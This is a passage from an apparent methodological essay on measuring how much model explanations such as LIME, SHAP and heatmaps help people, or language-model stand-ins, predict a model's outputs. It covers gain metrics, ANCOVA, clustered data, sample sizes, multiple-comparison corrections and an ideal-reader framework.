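| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| Predict the output | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| Predict the output | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Judge the effect of a change | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Judge the effect of a change | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Judge the effect of a change | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| Judge the effect of a change | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
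| Detect a data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| Detect a data error | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| Detect a data error | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Detect a data error | Model's outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The explanations that helped the agents most also helped people most. For the second and third tasks, this is fairly good evidence that when one explanation helps an agent much more than another, it will help people more too. The agents' scores don't reliably predict the size of that gap for people, or smaller differences between explanations. LIME added 39 points for the agent on the second task but only 21 for people, some of whom never learned to use it. On the same task, SHAP and GAM raised the agent's score slightly, while people scored slightly lower with them than with no explanation, although those differences weren't statistically significant.

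The match on the first task is less convincing. The agent gained 11.3 points from LIME and people gained 11.2, but the agent saw LIME's weights for every test item. Since the weights approximately add up to the model's output, the agent could probably infer the answer from them. The human figure averages Hase and Bansal's forward and counterfactual tests, so the two numbers measure different abilities and probably agree by coincidence.

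### A reader without practice effects

When a language model stands in for the human predictor, an experimenter can give one copy of the model the explanation and withhold it from an identical fresh copy. Fatigue and earlier exposure to the items or the other condition don't affect either copy's answers. The experimenter can therefore observe the same predictor's score both with and without the explanation, which is impossible with a person.

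This gives a clean estimate of the gain for that language model. Mayne and colleagues' confidence intervals are narrow because their five predictors made thousands of predictions each. But results from only five predictors are weak evidence of how much other predictors would vary, let alone people.

One difference between human and language model predictors is memory. A language model with 16 examples and explanations in its input can consult all of them word for word while it answers, whereas Hase and Bansal's participants had to remember theirs. An explanation that is informative but hard to remember will therefore seem more useful when tested with a language model than with people.

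A model standing in for a human predictor also has different prior knowledge. It may know far more medicine than an online worker, or behave much like the model it is predicting. Mayne and colleagues noticed that Gemma, when used as a predictor, appeared to favour explanations from its own model family. Such advantages can raise the no-explanation baseline and leave less room for improvement, so a strong stand-in may not benefit from an explanation that would help a person. They can also make an explanation more useful if understanding it takes knowledge that most people lack.

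People may also skim the tenth list of word weights or look only at the brightest part of a heatmap, while a program receives the whole explanation every time. Researchers therefore can't tell from the program's score whether a real user would read the explanation.

If a stand-in predicts better with an explanation, the explanation contains usable information, but people may not find or use it. If the stand-in doesn't improve, that is a reason to doubt the explanation, especially if several stand-ins had plenty of room to improve and none did. Researchers can reasonably use such results to choose which methods to test on people. To learn whether stand-ins can do more than help with that choice, they need to compare the gains of people and stand-ins on the same items under the same rules for answering.

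Sometimes the intended reader of an explanation is a language model, as when developers have one AI system check another's reasoning. A test that uses the same checking model as the predictor then measures directly, without a stand-in, how much explanations improve the intended reader's predictions.

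## Calculating the gain and its uncertainty

Suppose explanations raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60% on one model and from 80% to 88% on another. An experimenter can express each improvement as a difference, as a ratio to the baseline (like Colin and colleagues' Utility-*K*), or as a share of the possible improvement (like the normalised gain that Mayne and colleagues use).

| Accuracy without and with explanations | Difference | Ratio | Share of possible improvement |
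|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 60% | 10 points | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| 80% → 88% | 8 points | 1.10 | 0.40 |

The difference and the ratio are larger for the first model's explanations. The share is larger for the second model's, because they removed 8 of the remaining 20 points of error. The ranking by ratio reverses if the experimenter counts wrong answers instead of right ones, because errors fell to 80% of their earlier number on the first model and to 60% on the second.

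Such a reversal occurs in the study by Mayne and colleagues, where explanations added 7.8 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 8.1 for Gemini 3 Pro, but the normalised gains were 30.8% and 28.4%. These gaps are well within the margins of error, so neither model clearly explains itself better, even though a ranking would have to place one above the other.

The difference is the most useful figure for deciding whether explanations are worth providing, since it gives the number of extra correct predictions per hundred. The share is fairer for comparing models with different baselines, provided that people could in principle reach 100%. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, they could not, because the wandering line can obscure the peak or valley so much that even someone who knows the rule would get some plots wrong. If the highest attainable accuracy were 90%, going from 80% to 88% would be 0.80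 of the possible improvement instead of 0.40. Experimenters who publish both accuracies let readers calculate either score.

### Normalised gain in physics teaching

The share of possible improvement has a long history in physics teaching. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, compared 62 introductory mechanics courses with a total of 6,542 students. The classes' average scores before the course ranged from 18% to 71%, so Hake needed a measure that would treat them alike, and chose

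$$g=\frac{\text{post}-\text{pre}}{100-\text{pre}}$$

where *pre* and *post* are a class's average percentages before and after the course. Across the 62 courses, *g* had almost no correlation with the starting score (+0.02), while the plain difference was smaller for classes that started higher (−0.49). Traditional courses averaged 0.23 and courses with more student participation averaged 0.48.

In a later study, *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) examined 89 courses in several sciences and found a correlation of 0.43 between *g* and the starting score. They concluded that *g* is biased in favour of groups that start high. Men had the higher starting average in 41 of 43 courses, and *g* showed a larger effect on men in 33 of them, while Cohen's *d*, which divides the pre-post difference by the standard deviation of the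 scores, did so in only 22.

Well-prepared classes may really learn more, so the correlation doesn't prove bias. *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) describes a similar argument, that researchers who leave out other influences, such as scientific reasoning ability, may wrongly blame the measure. Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues (2024), in *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used*, defend *g* as an estimate of how fast people learn. Cohen's *d* also has a drawback for experiments on explanations, because the same gain in points produces a larger *d* among students who are similar to one another than among a mixed group of online workers.

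A more practical problem is that *g* becomes unstable near the ceiling. If a gain has a standard error of two points, *g* has a standard error of about 0.04 when the baseline is 50%, but 0.40 when it is 95%. The instability is worse for individuals. Nissen and colleagues note that a student's *g* can't exceed 1 but can fall to about −32, and *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) points out that *g* is undefined for a student who gets full marks on both tests.

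Consider three people who take a ten-item prediction test before and after explanations:

| Person | Before | After | Individual *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8 | 0.6 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 0.5 |
| C | 9 | 7 | −2.0 |

The average of the individual values is −0.3, which suggests that the explanations did harm. But the group's average score rose from 66.7% to 76.7%, which gives a *g* of +0.3. Bao (2006), in *Theoretical comparisons of average normalized gain calculations*, shows that these two calculations generally give different results. They usually agree closely for whole physics classes, but a case like person C's is much more likely with small groups and short tests, which are common in research on explanations. Experimenters should therefore calculate the share from group averages.

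Burkholder and colleagues claimed that class averages of the normalized gain follow a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean or standard deviation because extreme values are so frequent. Coletta (2023) disputes this in *Evidence for a normal distribution of normalized gains*.

### Change scores and regression on the earlier test

Nissen and colleagues quote the psychometricians Cronbach and Furby, who advised researchers with questions about gain scores to "frame their questions in other ways". One alternative is to ask what later score a person with a given earlier score achieves. Zu (2026) reports in *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial-Achievement Spectrum* that physics educators are taking a similar approach, increasingly modeling the later score as a function of the earlier one. Zu also proposes plotting gains by starting score, because two classes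 with the same average can differ in who improved. For instance, explanations might help only the people who began near chance.

Statisticians call the adjustment for an earlier test, described above, analysis of covariance, or ANCOVA. It fits the equation

$$\text{post}_i=a+b\,\text{pre}_i+\tau\,G_i+e_i$$

to everyone's scores, where $G_i$ is 1 for people who saw explanations and 0 for the rest, and $e_i$ is whatever the equation fails to predict. The coefficient τ is the explanation gain. ANCOVA estimates *b* from the data, whereas a change score (the later score minus the earlier one) fixes it at 1.

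With random assignment, both methods give the right answer on average, because neither group has a head start except by luck. ANCOVA is usually more precise because it picks the *b* that leaves the least unexplained variation. If both tests have standard deviation *s* and correlate at *r*, the variance left over per person is

$$\underbrace{s^2}_{\text{later score alone}}\qquad \underbrace{2(1-r)\,s^2}_{\text{change score}}\qquad \underbrace{(1-r^2)\,s^2}_{\text{ANCOVA}}$$

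With a correlation of 0.55, these are 1, 0.90 and 0.70 times $s^2$. Change scores would therefore reduce the sample needed in the earlier two-group example from 332 people only to about 299, while ANCOVA would reduce it to 232.

Without random assignment, the two methods can contradict each other no matter how many people take part. The psychologist Frederic Lord illustrated this in 1967 with an invented example about university students' diet. Over a year, neither the men's nor the women's average weight changes. One statistician compares the changes and finds no difference between the sexes. Another adjusts for starting weight and finds that men gained more than women who started at the same weight. This is known as Lord's paradox because both calculations are correct.

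The same thing could happen if an experimenter gave explanations to computer science students and used online workers as the control group. Say the students average 80% on both tests and the workers average 60% on both. The change scores show a gain of zero. With a *b* of 0.55, ANCOVA gives 20 − 0.55 × 20, or a gain of 9 points. The true gain is zero if the students would have scored 80% again without explanations, and 9 points if they would have dropped to 71%, as expected if they were the same kind of people as the workers and had been lucky on the first test. The scores alone can't show how the students would have done without explanations. Random assignment would make the control group a guide to that.

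### Answers that are not independent

Experiments on explanations collect many answers from few people, and treating those answers as independent can make the confidence interval too narrow. In the hotel-review experiment by Arora and colleagues, about 25 workers who saw the simple classifier's weights tried to flip its output on 20 training reviews each, and succeeded 36.7% of the time. If those roughly 500 attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 32% to 41%. The published interval runs from 24.8% to 49.3%, almost three times as wide. Presumably some workers learned to flip most reviews and others almost none, so each worker's later attempts added little information to the earlier ones.

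A standard formula says how much information is lost. If each person gives *m* answers, and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person, the variance of the average is

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

times what it would be with independent answers. For the hotel reviews this factor is about 8.4, so the 500 attempts were worth about 60 independent ones.

Repeated items have the same effect. If the true gain varies from review to review with a standard deviation of 20 points, and everyone takes the test on the same 32 reviews, the estimated gain for reviews in general has a standard error of at least 20/√32, or 3.5 points, even if thousands of people take part.

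Hase and Bansal allowed for both kinds of repetition with a block bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. For each condition, the procedure is:

1. Draw as many people as took part, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw the test items in the same way.
3. Collect the drawn people's answers to the drawn items and calculate the change in accuracy.
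4. Repeat this many times and use the spread of the results as the margin of error.

Bootstrapping people and items together is a sensible method, but it works poorly with three or four people per condition. Three people can produce only ten different samples, and each sample has a one-in-nine chance of containing the same person three times. On average, the bootstrap then understates the variance between people by a third. Resampling people and items together also counts the random noise in single answers more than once, which widens the intervals. It is hard to say which error is larger here.

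Arora and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, a regression that includes both the effects the experimenter wants to measure and random variation between groups of observations. They divided participants into five cohorts, each with its own test reviews, and fitted

$$y=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{treatment}}\,x_{\text{treatment}}+\alpha_{\text{cohort}}\,x_{\text{cohort}}$$

where *y* is, for instance, the percentage of outputs flipped. The term $\alpha_{\text{cohort}}$ absorbs the luck of getting an easy or difficult set of reviews. The model has no term for the individual person or review, which would be a serious omission if they had taken the margins of error straight from it. They bootstrapped the margins instead, and the results are wide enough to suggest that differences between workers did count.

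### A model of single answers

Percentages are awkward in a regression, since a straight line can run past 100%. A logistic model avoids this by predicting the logarithm of the odds that an answer is correct. For an experiment with two groups and two tests, a suitable one is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{after}+\beta_2\,\text{expl}+\beta_3\,(\text{after}\times\text{expl})+u_{\text{person}}+v_{\text{item}}$$

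Here *p* is the probability that a particular person correctly predicts the model's output on a particular item. *After* is 1 on the second test and 0 on the first, and *expl* is 1 for people in the group that receives explanations. The last two terms account for differences in people's skill and items' difficulty.

The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the practice effect, measured by the change in the control group. $\beta_2$ measures any head start the explanation group had. The explanation gain is $\beta_3$, the extra change in the group that saw explanations. In a pre-post study without a control group, such as Hase and Bansal's, the model would have only the *after* term, and its coefficient would combine practice with the effect of the explanations.

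In the earlier invented case, the explanation group goes from 62% to 72% and the control group from 62% to 68%. If we ignore the terms for people and items, $\beta_1$ is 0.26, $\beta_2$ is 0 and $\beta_3$ is 0.19. The explanations multiply the odds of a correct prediction by $e^{0.19}$, or 1.21. Few readers find odds intuitive, so it is better to convert the result back into predicted accuracies of 72% with explanations and 68% without.

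The model as written assumes that everyone benefits equally. But in Baer and colleagues' experiment, even fully correct heatmaps helped only some of the people. The experimenter should also let the effect of the explanations vary between people, and between items where the data allow it. Otherwise the margin of error for $\beta_3$ will be too small.

One group can also improve more in odds while the other improves more in percentage points. If a group with explanations went from 80% to 88% and a control group from 50% to 60%, $\beta_3$ would be positive (0.20), even though the control group gained two points more. Random assignment mostly prevents this because the groups start at about the same level.

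### How many people to recruit

Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people per group. They assumed that accuracy would have a standard deviation of 17.3 points, which is the value for scores spread evenly between 35% and 95%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ with a one-tailed test at the 5% level, an experimenter needs this many people per group:

$$n=2\left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

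The 1.645 comes from the 5% level and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. With *s* = 17.3 and *n* = 50, the smallest difference the experiment can reliably detect is 8.6 points. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 148 people per group.

That calculation is optimistic for a study of explanation gain. It uses a one-tailed test, which tests for an effect in only one direction. This suited Baer and colleagues' prediction that worse heatmaps lower accuracy, but explanations can help or harm, so the test should be two-tailed, with 1.96 replacing 1.645. The assumed standard deviation was also too low for the better heatmaps. The actual standard deviations were equivalent to about 21 points for both fully correct heatmaps and those with 85% overlap.

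| Gain to detect | *s* = 17.3, one-tailed | *s* = 17.3, two-tailed | *s* = 21, two-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 37 per group | 47 | 69 |
| 5 points | 148 | 188 | 277 |
| 3 points | 411 | 522 | 769 |

Doubling the test from 20 to 40 items would reduce the number of people needed by only about a fifth, because a longer test reduces only the variation due to luck. At about 60% accuracy, luck on 20 items accounts for a standard deviation of 11 points, and the rest of the 17.3-point standard deviation comes from real differences between people.

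### No effect or too few people

A non-significant result can mean that explanations make no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Baer and colleagues planned for this by running two tests on every comparison. The first checks whether accuracy is lower with the worse heatmaps. The other, a non-inferiority test, checks whether the data rule out a loss of ten percentage points or more, which is two extra errors in 20 plots.

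| Significant loss? | Loss of ten points ruled out? | Their conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Meaningful reduction |
| Yes | Yes | Small but detectable |
| No | Yes | No meaningful difference |
| No | No | Inconclusive |

An ordinary significance test would not distinguish between the last two rows. The step from 70% to 55% overlap belongs in the third row and the step from 100% to 85% in the fourth, but neither loss was significant. The label "meaningful reduction" is slightly too strong, because it also covers the step from 85% to 70% overlap, where the estimated loss of 8.1 points is smaller than the margin.

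To show that explanations don't help, an experimenter would test whether the data rule out a gain large enough to make the explanations worth providing. The margin, which is the smallest such gain, has to be fixed beforehand.

Hase and Bansal didn't test whether their results rule out a gain of a given size, but their confidence intervals allow an approximate test. The margins of error on their 20 estimates range from 7.9 to 13.3 points. In one-tailed tests at the 5% level, two estimates show a gain, eight rule out a gain of ten points, and ten are inconclusive. Four of the eight come from the forward test, where LIME is the only method that could still have helped that much. None of the 20 estimates rules out a gain of five points. The study is therefore fair evidence that most of these methods don't produce large improvements in the forward test, but it provides very little evidence about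 modest ones.

### Twenty tests on the same responses

Another weakness of Hase and Bansal's two significant results is that they come from 20 tests. If no method had any effect, 20 tests at the 5% level would produce one false positive on average, and the chance of two or more would be about 26% if the tests were independent. The true chance is hard to calculate because the tests overlap. Every response counts in two of them, once under its type of data and once under its type of test.

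The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the .05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives .0025 for 20 tests. Hase and Bansal mention no correction in describing their analysis, and their two results have *p*-values of .014 and .032. Neither would be significant even after correcting for just the five methods within one type of data or test, which lowers the threshold to .01.

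Baer and colleagues also made no correction for their five comparisons, reasoning that each answers a separate question. This made little difference, because they had registered the comparisons in advance and all three significant *p*-values were .006 or lower. The same reasoning is a weaker defence of Hase and Bansal. Someone who wants to use LIME on income records has no interest in how prototypes did on film reviews, but readers of the paper hear about LIME on income records because it was one of the two results out of 20 that stood out, and a correction is meant for that kind of selection.

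Selection also exaggerates the size of an effect. LIME's change on income records had a margin of error of 8.8 points, so it could reach significance only if it was larger than that. If the true gain were 4 points, any significant estimate would be more than double that. The obvious next step would be a new experiment on LIME and income records alone, with a control group. Even without the control group, reliably detecting a gain of 5 points would take about six times as many people, and about six times as many test records, as Hase and Bansal had in that condition.

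### What an ideal reader could gain

When an experiment is large enough to show that explanations didn't help, the explanations may have contained nothing useful, or people may have failed to use what was there. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, separate these cases by calculating how well an ideal reader would do. This reader knows how often every combination of evidence and truth occurs, and always gives the answer with the highest expected score. With information *V*, the ideal reader's average score is

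$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

where *v* is the information in a particular case, *a* an answer, *s* the truth and *u* the score for giving that answer when that is the truth. Without any information, the ideal reader gives the same best guess every time and scores $R_\varnothing$. Guo and colleagues then define three values:

- **Theoretic value**, $R_X-R_\varnothing$, is the most that anyone could gain from the inputs *X*.
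- **Human-complementary value**, $R_X-R_H$, is how much of that remains once the ideal reader has already learned what it can from people's unaided answers *H*.
- **Behavioural value** is the improvement that explanations actually cause in people's scores.

A program computes the explanation from the input and the model's output, so an ideal reader who has both learns nothing more from it. This is why the first two formulas leave it out. Explanations can help only because real readers don't extract everything from the input. To judge a particular explanation, Guo and colleagues therefore hide the input and calculate how much the explanation *Z* adds to people's unaided answers, which is $R_{H\cup Z}-R_H$.

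They applied this to two earlier studies of people who made judgements with AI help. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations added almost nothing to what an ideal reader could learn from people's own answers, and people's accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. Researchers could have predicted this result from a pilot without explanations.

In the other study, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, which they did badly on their own. Heatmaps with useful information raised their accuracy by 10 points, but random heatmaps raised it by 7, so much of the benefit may have come from something other than the heatmaps' content.

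In a third example, a language model standing in for a person left some information unused. It had to judge whether another model had learned from toxic comments, based on a list of the most important features in that model's internal activity. Three features gave an ideal reader nearly all the available information, but they raised the stand-in's accuracy by only 2 points, and five features raised it by 4.

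All these examples score judgements about the truth. In a test of simulatability, the "truth" is the model's output, and this causes a difficulty, because the output depends entirely on the input. An ideal reader who knows how inputs and outputs go together would predict every output perfectly without any explanation, so $R_X$ is always 100%. The comparison between $R_{H\cup Z}$ and $R_H$ still works, at least in a counterfactual test, where each explanation belongs to a particular test item. The results might look like this for two invented explanations:

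| Accuracy | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| People without the explanation | 63% | 63% |
| Ideal reader with people's unaided answers and the explanation | 65% | 85% |
| People with the explanation | 64% | 64% |

Explanations A and B each add one point. A contains almost no further useful information, so more training or better design won't help. B contains a great deal that people missed, so it may be worth presenting differently. Hase and Bansal's Anchor for the "bittersweet" review resembles A, because its rule didn't apply once the word was gone.

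The experimenter has to estimate the ideal reader's knowledge from a limited number of cases. If every explanation is a different text that occurs once, a naive calculation gives 100% accuracy, because each explanation can be matched to the answer that went with it. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar inputs and similar explanations, then checking that the ideal reader does about as well on cases left out of the calculation. The 32 test items in Hase and Bansal's longer tests would be too few to form useful groups, so the experimenter would need explanations and model outputs for many more inputs. Those are easy to produce, but $R_{H\cup Z}$ also requires people's unaided answers for each input.
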